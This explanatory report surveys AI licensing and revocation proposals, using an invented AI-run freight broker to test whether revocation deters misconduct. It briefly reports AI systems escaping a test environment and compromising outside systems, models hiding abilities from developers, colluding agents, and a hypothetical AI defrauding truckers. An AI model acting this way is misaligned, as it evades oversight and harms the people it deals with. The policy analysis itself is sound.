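# Frontier AI licensing and license revocation as a deterrent for AI-run firms

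## What is an AI license, and what would a firm lose with it?

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get government permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models, much as they need permission to run a bank or a nuclear reactor. The permission would come with conditions, and the government could revoke it. Lawmakers, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have argued for versions of the idea since 2023, but the United States has not adopted one. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation points out, specified that the order should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

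Most of these proposals concern the companies that make models. But AI systems may also come to manage ordinary businesses. Nobody can send an AI manager to prison, so losing permission to operate may be the heaviest penalty available. Whether that threat would keep an AI-run business honest depends first on what kind of permission it could lose.

### Licenses and their near relations

A license here means an authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The authority attaches conditions, and it can withdraw the permission for a time (suspension) or for good (revocation). For example, even a skilled doctor breaks the law by practicing without a medical license.

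Registration requires you to tell an authority who you are and what you do, but you don't need its permission. Car owners, for example, register their cars. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registers as the basis for much else that governments and courts do, since nobody can tax, inspect or sue a party they cannot identify. According to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a licensing agency usually reviews an applicant at length before granting a license, while registration is closer to filling in a form.

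An approval covers a single product. In the United States, for example, a team at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends six to ten months reviewing the trial results for each new medicine before a company can sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying this kind of approval to frontier AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety. The FDA had already approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues.

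Certification by a private body has no legal force of its own. A manufacturer that loses a rabbinical agency's kosher certification may still sell its food, though some customers will stop buying it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect voluntary certification of AI developers to help build the testing bodies and habits that regulation needs, but they doubt it would be enough by itself for the most capable models.

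A corporate charter brings a company into legal existence. In Delaware, anyone can get one by filing a short certificate. The new company can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, but it still needs a license to take deposits or run a pharmacy. Rulers used to grant charter and license together, giving guilds and trading companies both legal existence and the exclusive right to a trade. Bank charters still combine the two, which is why economists who study banks often use the term "charter value" where others use "franchise value."

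Whether the authority may refuse or withdraw permission is a better guide to which of these a business is dealing with than the official name. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or charter, and lists revocation and suspension among the sanctions an agency can impose. Pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it agrees.

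Some AI proposals fall on both sides of that line. In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry for frontier models that would start as a duty to inform but could lead to developers needing permission. A developer would disclose a model's size, training data and known risks, and would not have to meet any standard. But commercial buyers would have to check a model's registration before using it, and the government could suspend the registration if it learned of a serious enough danger.

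### Company or model, development or deployment

An AI license could attach to the company, as a bank's does, and leave the company free to change its products, or it could attach to each model, as FDA approval attaches to each drug. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that banks and drugs are regulated differently because their risks arise differently. A manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous, whereas a lapse inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think frontier AI resembles banking in this respect, because a developer may let a foreign government steal its methods or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, and no test of a finished model would reveal either failure.

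Models are also hard to license because they change so fast. A law aimed at models needs a rule for which ones count, and the usual proposal has been a threshold of 10^26 operations for training compute, the number of calculations used to produce a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than some amount, for instance $1 billion a year, on developing general-purpose AI, though they leave open whether the law should require a license. Developers also revise their models frequently, and Guha and colleagues ask how large a revision has to be before the developer must apply again. If the bar were low, the regulator would get more applications than it could handle, and if it were high, the regulator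 would soon be supervising models that are no longer in use.

Licensing companies rather than models also leaves a gap, since a spending threshold would miss a small developer that found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply. The choice affects deterrence mostly by changing how much a developer can lose. A developer that loses the license for one model can still sell its others, but losing a company license would end its whole business.

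The other choice is when the company needs permission. Guha and colleagues find that most proposals would require a license at deployment, when a model is put into wide use. Anderljung and colleagues argue that this may be too late, because thieves can take a model before its release, and a developer can use a model in-house, with large effects on the world, without ever releasing it. They suggest that a development license may also be needed, conditional on such things as security against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. Precedents for licensing at this stage are less common, but in the United States, for example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

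*Certified Safe* describes a system in which a developer needs approval before training a model and again before deploying it. The regulator first grants a Training Authorization based on the developer's timetable, security measures and estimates of how the model's abilities will grow. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. If the finished model passes, the developer receives a document setting out the conditions under which it may deploy the model.

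### A freight broker run by AI

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make both the day-to-day and the strategic decisions, whoever legally owns it. A law firm whose partners draft contracts with a chatbot does not qualify, because the partners still decide which clients to take and what to charge. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't qualify either, because people run them. Hadfield discusses a closer case. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an AI agent could make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting from $100,000. To pass, the agent would have to research the market, sign supply contracts, set prices and perhaps hire people. Hadfield's subject is agents rather than firms, but such an agent would in effect be running a small company.

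Larkfield Freight, an invented example, is a freight broker that finds trucks for businesses with goods to move. It charges the shipper one price, pays the trucking company a lower one and keeps the difference. An AI system finds the customers, negotiates the rates, decides when to pay the trucking companies and chooses which markets to enter. Larkfield owns almost nothing. It rents its model from the laboratory that built it, through an API credential (the key that lets a customer's software use a model hosted by its provider), and rents computing power for its other software from a cloud company. A human investor owns the shares and reads a monthly summary.

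If the shipper pays before the trucker asks for payment, a freight broker can cheat by keeping the money, and some human-run brokers do withhold payment. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) licenses brokers and requires each to post $75,000 of security, in a bond or a trust fund, from which unpaid truckers can claim. FMCSA's rule *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* includes an estimate that about 1.3 percent of brokers, or 429 in 2022, have claims paid out of their security in a given year. The agency describes its data as limited, and a broker may fail to pay because its business is failing as easily as because it is dishonest.

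### Where Larkfield could lose permission

Larkfield's own permit to trade is the most direct target. Federal law calls it a registration, but it is a license by the test above. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of brokers*, the Secretary of Transportation registers a broker only if the Secretary finds that it has enough experience and is "fit, willing, and able" to do the work and follow the rules. The broker must also employ, as an officer, someone with three years' relevant experience or proven knowledge of the industry. Larkfield employs one such person, who makes no decisions. A court may or may not accept this arrangement.

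FMCSA can suspend a broker's permit quickly. When claims pull a broker's security below $75,000, the Code of Federal Regulations requires FMCSA to send a notice. The broker then has seven business days to restore the money, settle the claims by other means or show that there was a mistake. If it does not respond, FMCSA suspends its authority to operate. Heavy Duty Trucking (2013) reported that nearly 10 percent of brokers, some 2,000 by one count, lost their permits in December 2013 after the required bond went up, though it was unclear how many had surrendered them voluntarily. Those brokers lacked a bond, so the episode is evidence that the agency will withdraw permits, but it is little evidence of how the agency punishes fraud.

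Larkfield also depends on its model and its compute. The laboratory could cancel the API credential, and the cloud company could close the account. Today either step would be a private firm ending a contract, with no license involved, but a government could require one. Hadfield proposes requiring AI agents to register and anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration, so that revocation would cut the agent off from its customers. Compute could carry a license too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a cryptographic key to unlock a set amount of work. After that work the key expires, and the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. Since Larkfield rents its compute, the operator would be the cloud company.

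The license furthest from Larkfield is that of the laboratory that built the model. If a government required such a license and then revoked it, the laboratory might have to stop serving the model, and Larkfield would lose the model that makes its decisions at the same time as every other customer, honest or not. Most of the licensing proposals concern this kind of license and would affect Larkfield only as a side effect. Larkfield could try to recover by renting a model from a competing laboratory.

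### What revocation takes away

Larkfield, which has no trucks or warehouses, stands to lose the commissions it expects to earn in future years from shippers who know it and truckers who expect it to pay. The value today of those future profits is its franchise value. Revocation destroys that value, except for whatever the firm can carry over to a new name or another line of business. Suppose that on an ordinary day Larkfield owes truckers $1 million, of which the bond covers $75,000. The licensing system can deter Larkfield from keeping the other $925,000 only if its future business is worth more to it than that money.

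The threat of revocation deters a firm if the firm refrains from misconduct because it expects to lose more than it gains. Revocation can also work by incapacitation, which removes the firm's ability to commit misconduct, whatever the firm wants. Anderljung and colleagues list the two separately, as deterrence through penalties and published cases, and as the power to bar bad actors from the market. Hadfield links the two, arguing that revocation can "quickly shut off the economic value of an agent" and so create an incentive for lawful conduct. The shut-off works on any agent, but it creates an incentive only if whatever directs the agent foresees it and counts it as a loss, and Hadfield does not show that an AI system would.

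Deterrence and incapacitation can each occur without the other. Suppose FMCSA revokes Larkfield's permit, but Larkfield keeps its model, cloud account and bank account. The software can keep booking loads illegally as long as shippers fail to check the public register, so revocation has not incapacitated the firm. But the prospect of losing law-abiding customers may have deterred Larkfield from fraud for years beforehand. That threat would not deter Larkfield if its AI gave no weight to profits beyond the current quarter, or if the owner were about to close the company anyway. Canceling the API credential would still stop the fraud, but only after someone had noticed it, and by then some truckers would have gone unpaid. Revoking the laboratory's license would also halt Larkfield, at least until it found another model. The threat of that would hardly deter Larkfield, because one small customer's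 conduct has little bearing on whether the laboratory keeps its license.

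## Who has proposed licensing frontier AI, and for what?

The best-known proposal to license AI came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a license. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. The agency would enforce safety standards, with tests for abilities such as a model copying itself onto other computers, and outside experts would audit the companies.

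Altman was mainly worried about models much stronger than those of 2023, and wanted Congress to exempt small companies and open-source projects below the threshold. Critics still accused OpenAI of supporting licensing to keep competitors out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, also favored an agency, with an FDA-style safety review before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI. By 2024, *Certified Safe* listed the heads of Anthropic and of RAND, a research institute, among public supporters of approval regulation.

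### Why permission in advance

Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued in July 2023 that punishing companies after they do something wrong, as most law does, may not be enough for frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice them. Once the model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. If somebody steals or publishes the model, copies spread quickly, and a fine would not bring them back.

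The paper offers two ways to make developers comply with safety standards. A supervisory authority could look for violations and punish them, or the government could require a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps also to develop one. The authors would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

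That restriction is hard to apply because a regulator must decide who needs a license before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues therefore define frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous abilities, and suggest starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute. They concede that their definition is too imprecise to put into law.

The paper's examples of danger include a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, carries out catastrophic cyberattacks or evades human control. A freight broker that cheats truckers is a much smaller problem, and neither the paper nor most of the later proposals rely on it to justify licensing. Anyone who applies these proposals to AI-run firms is making an inference that their sponsors did not make.

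### What a licensed developer would have to do

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had presided over Altman's hearing, published a one-page outline for a law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A facial recognition model can be small and cheap, so the framework would also cover companies whose models are far from the frontier.

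The framework proposes a "licensing regime" but requires companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. It also refers to companies "seeking licenses," so the senators presumably meant that the body could refuse a license, though they did not give grounds for refusal.

Registration would mean giving the body information about each model. The framework also calls for a public database, where consumers and researchers could look up models and see when one had caused significant harm. A developer would then have to maintain four programs as conditions of its license:

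- Risk management, which usually means a standing process for finding hazards and reducing them. The framework sets no level of risk that would be too high.
- Testing before deployment. It leaves open which tests a developer must run and what result would be good enough. Nothing in it requires permission before training.
- Data governance, or control over what data the company collects and how it uses them. A separate provision would have developers disclose essential facts about their training data to users.
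- Reporting of adverse incidents, so that the body hears about failures after release.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses, but it is unclear whether it could audit them again afterward. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

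A company has to keep all four programs going, and it can get a license and then let its testing lapse. The obvious remedy is to take the license away, but the words "revocation" and "suspension" appear nowhere in the text. The omission is odd, because Altman had proposed revocation to the same two senators in May, and a bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced that July would have made the licenses of dominant technology platforms revocable. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework relies instead on enforcement by the oversight body and on lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed. The senators may have taken revocation for granted, since an outline this short leaves out a great deal.

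Larkfield would not need this license, since it develops no models. But it might be covered by a separate requirement that companies using AI to make consequential decisions tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. If refusing to pay a trucker counts as such a decision, Larkfield would need a person with the authority to overrule its AI.

### Permission before training

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework leaves almost every detail of the review to the regulator, and *Certified Safe* fills in those details. It opens with a case from 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The drug contained diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In 1938, Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety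 before selling a new drug. AI developers in 2024 were in much the same position as drug makers before that law, since any testing before release was voluntary.

The scheme requires one approval before training and another before release, following the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. It applies to any model that a company plans to train with compute above a large threshold. Before authorizing the training, the regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. It then monitors the training while it and the company draw up the list of requirements for release, called a Certification Basis. The company plans a set of experiments for each requirement, and the regulator verifies the results. A company whose model passes also gets instructions for keeping it safe and secure after release.

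Suppose one item is that the model must not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company might propose a trial in which some volunteers plan the work with the model's help and others with only a search engine. If the volunteers with the model did much better, the model would fail that item. By then the company would have paid for training, which cost more than $100 million for the most capable models of 2024.

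*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which at the time had seen two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure somewhat overstates how well certification works, because it leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 aboard the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Good pilots, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed to the domestic record, and AI has no equivalent of most of these.

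A greater difficulty is knowing what to test. Aviation regulators roughly know this, and an engineer can load a wing until it breaks. For an AI model, *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it may be hard to write a complete list of requirements or to find experiments that reliably show the model meets them. It also warns that companies could use unapproved models internally, that a compute threshold could catch many safe models, and that licensing could harm American innovation. Its most urgent recommendations are therefore for work that would come before licensing, such as better tests, a first attempt at defining when a model is ready for release, and better ways to detect large uses of compute.

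In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress to adopt, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would sort AI systems into four tiers, from low concern to extremely high concern, and a new federal agency would require permits for the more dangerous ones. Developers of plainly narrow tools, such as weather forecasters or self-driving cars, could use a short form to claim an exemption. The agency would also track who owned the most advanced AI chips, and in an emergency it could order a halt to dangerous work. The group wanted those powers in place before a catastrophe because it thought Congress would be too slow to create them during one.

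### A test that nobody can fail

Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market. The bill is much weaker than drug approval, though this description makes the two sound alike.

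It covers any system that used more than 10^26 operations in training. The developer would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does). A developer that failed to do so could not release the model, for sale or as a free download. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

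The department would test the model against skilled attackers and give the developer a formal report on the risks, but no score is required for release. If the report found that a model hides its abilities from its own developers, one of the behaviors the bill tells the department to look for, a developer that had cooperated fully could still release it the next day. The department might be able to insist on finishing its tests first, since the bill does not define "participate." But it could not refuse permission based on the results, which makes the scheme closer to registration than to a license, although it would demand far more information than most registers do.

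Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because of the compulsory disclosure and the penalty, and expects it to grow into active regulation. The bill does point toward regulation, since the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of enactment. It would also have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalization, if that seemed likely to arise. The two senators had called for licensing outright in 2023, but by 2025 they wanted to collect evidence first. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

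A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, well under half of the $1 billion in annual development spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested as a threshold for covering a company. The daily fine is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. Still, a developer could compare the likely fine with the profits from a release, which it could not do if the penalty were the loss of its whole business.

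Larkfield could conceivably come under this bill, which defines "developer" to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in commerce. Renting a model through an API would probably not make Larkfield a developer, but it might have to join the program if it downloaded a large open model and retrained it heavily on freight negotiations. The tests would have little to do with cheating truckers, though. The bill defines scheming as deceiving a system's designers or operators, so an AI that defrauded truckers on its owner's instructions would not meet the definition.

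As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since the day of its introduction, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Licensing differs from compulsory testing most clearly when the regulator is slow. A developer that needs a license must wait for a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a testing framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

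American drug law once had a similar weakness. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market partly by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Since Congress changed the rule in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

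In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers obtain a license before releasing a frontier model, with the tier of license depending on how widely they meant to share it. Reviewers would assess only whether the model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. That December the group introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put the reviewers in the Department of Commerce. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

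Senator Adam Schiff announced the latest proposal, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Department of Commerce would run the system, but independent verification organizations would do the testing. The quality of a license would therefore depend on private testers, whom someone would have to pay and supervise.

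Schiff had explained the motive in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The senator wrote that researchers and developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Schiff thought one of the most promising ideas was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Of the reasons sponsors have given for licensing, the fear of colluding agents comes closest to the problem of AI-run firms, although the license would still belong to the company that made the model.

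The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that appeared the same week as the MONITOR Act, is not a licensing bill, but Hashim and colleagues consider it stronger than the MONITOR Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. The MONITOR Act requires permission for release, so a developer could apparently use a dangerous model in-house without asking. *Certified Safe* had counted unapproved internal use among the main problems for any such scheme.

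Hashim and colleagues also say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration's scheme is officially voluntary, and the June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory license. If companies wait for the government's approval anyway before releasing a model, the bill would change their practice less than its text suggests. It would give the government a clear legal basis for refusing approval and give developers rules to hold the government to.

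Neither the MONITOR Act nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is likely to become law in its current form. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Registering in New York, filing in China

So far, American states have chosen to require disclosure from frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration. These developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to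 $1 million for a first violation.

New York does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer with an alarming model can still register, and if it files the required paperwork and reports incidents, the state has no license to revoke. Registration does give the state someone to hold responsible. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have gone further. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would create a public federal register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners. A similar rule would be useful for AI-run firms, where it may be hard to tell which human is responsible for the business, but the bill covers only developers.

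China, by contrast, uses a mild word, "filing," for a strict requirement. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Although "filing" sounds like New York's registration, in practice officials test the service and can hold up the application, and a company cannot lawfully launch until it completes the process. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after clearing the process. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted 346 services.

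China's tests are more specific than those in most American proposals. Technical guidance from February 2024 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The company must also show that its model declines at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Many of the forbidden subjects are political. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch. It is weak evidence that a government can detect the dangers that worry the sponsors of American proposals, because checking whether a chatbot will criticize the Communist Party is much easier than checking whether it will deceive its developer.

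China also asks less of a company that rents a model than of one that builds it. A business whose public app simply calls a model that has already passed needs only a lighter registration with the local office. The measures do not apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese Larkfield that used its model only to run its own business would probably need no permission for the AI.

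### The proposals side by side

| Proposal or law | Who needs permission | For what | From whom | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 2023 | Developers above a capability threshold | AI work above the threshold | A new federal agency | Safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Developers of the highest-risk models | Deployment, perhaps development | A government regulator | Compliance with safety standards, such as risk assessment and outside scrutiny |
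| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developing such models | An independent oversight body | Registration, risk management, testing, data governance, incident reporting |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Developers above a large compute threshold | Training, then deployment | A federal regulator | Security measures before training; passing agreed experiments before release |
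| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Developers of more dangerous systems | Developing and deploying them | A new federal agency | A permit, with a short form to exempt narrow tools |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations, though no approval is needed | Release | Department of Energy | Taking part in testing; handing over code, data and weights on request |
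| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Release | A new regulator in the Department of Commerce | Approval, after testing by independent organizations |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | Nobody; large developers must register | No permission required | New York State keeps the register | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| China's filing system, since 2023 | Companies offering generative AI that can influence public opinion | Public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | A security assessment and an accepted filing |

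## When could permission be withdrawn?

Most licensing proposals describe in some detail how a company would get permission but hardly mention how the company could lose it. The clearest revocation clause is in the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, a bill only incidentally about AI that U.S. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023. It would have created a federal commission to regulate online platforms and license the dominant ones. The bill died at the end of that Congress.

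### Repeated, egregious and illegal

The commission's licensing office would have had to grant a license to every operator of a platform that the commission designated as dominant. The government could have refused a foreign applicant on national security grounds, but it could not have refused an American company. The license would therefore have done little to keep bad operators out, and would mainly have given the government something it could revoke.

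To revoke a license, the office would file a petition with the commission, which would look for misconduct with these features:

- It was illegal. Breaking the commission's own rules or orders would count.
- It was repeated, so a single violation would not be enough.
- It was egregious, a word the bill does not define.
- It caused significant harm to the platform's users, to the operator's employees, shareholders or business partners, or to communities where the operator does business.
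- The operator had not addressed the causes, for example by firing the executives who oversaw the misconduct.

The bill describes these as factors to consider, so the commission might have been able to act when the evidence on one of them was thin. But the operator could challenge the decision in court, so the commission would have been unwise to skip any of them.

Revocation would also have been slow. The operator would have had 180 days to answer the petition, and the commission up to 180 more to rule. The license would have ended a year after the ruling or a year after the commission determined that a court challenge would not succeed, whichever was later. If both sides had used all their time and nobody had sued, the operator would have kept its license for nearly two years after the petition. The delay would have given customers time to move and a wrongly accused operator time to defend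 itself. But an operator that knows it must close in a year has little future business to lose by behaving badly.

Once the year was up, the Warren–Graham bill would have barred the company from operating in the United States, and federal law would have stopped treating it as a corporation. The company would thus have lost something like a corporate charter along with its license.

An operator could probably avoid all this by dealing with the causes of its misconduct before the commission ruled. Warren and Graham had in mind companies run by people, where removing a chief executive is painful. If a law used the same wording for AI-run firms, the nearest equivalent for Larkfield would be replacing the model that cheated the truckers. That might take an afternoon, and Larkfield would keep its permit and its customers.

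The bill also required the operator's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information security officer, "or the respective equivalents," to certify together every year that the company was complying with the bill's rules on transparency, competition, privacy and national security. An officer who knowingly lied could be fined up to $10 million and imprisoned for up to five years. An AI-run firm could find a human to sign, but a person who takes no part in its decisions may not know that the certificate is false, in which case signing it would not be a crime under the bill.

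### Halting a dangerous model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Lieu's website.

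Depending on the threat, officials could order the company to throttle the model's abilities, limit who may use it, suspend it or shut it down completely. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The idea has some support among Republican leaders. In October, House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

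Covered companies would also have to be able to suspend individual accounts. This could matter for AI-run firms, because a laboratory could then cut off Larkfield and keep serving its other customers. But the bill addresses catastrophes, which do not include a failure to pay truckers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same week, sets out a procedure in much more detail. In the July version, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

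- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes theft by false pretenses, which is close to what Larkfield would be committing if its AI booked trucks without intending to pay. But the $925,000 Larkfield could keep is less than a thousandth of the threshold. More than a thousand brokers using the same model would have to cheat at once to reach it, and officials would have to treat all the cheating as a single incident.

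The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The Secretary must lift any order once the danger has passed.

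The Secretary never has to find that the developer broke a rule. A developer that disobeys an order can be fined up to $10 million a day, and those responsible for willful violations can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

The July version is unusually thorough in preventing a developer from evading an order by renaming the model or moving it to a sister company. An order binds the developer's affiliates and successors and covers modified copies of the model. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

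Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The original bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting to create what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, calls a uniform national standard. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues report. It still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

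### Who has to go to court

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

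Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, although the two set nearly the same threshold of harm. They differ more importantly in who must act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues an order and the developer has to stop while it objects. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before the developer had to stop. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short. But the department would need persuasive evidence, and the developer would have most of it at that point.

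The draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar clause for action taken on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and it applies even to the President. The argument for such a clause is that a single emergency power with hearings and deadlines would give developers more protection than powers designed for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic models. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that relying on such powers, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix soon. A single emergency power would, however, leave everyone dependent on one official's willingness to use it.

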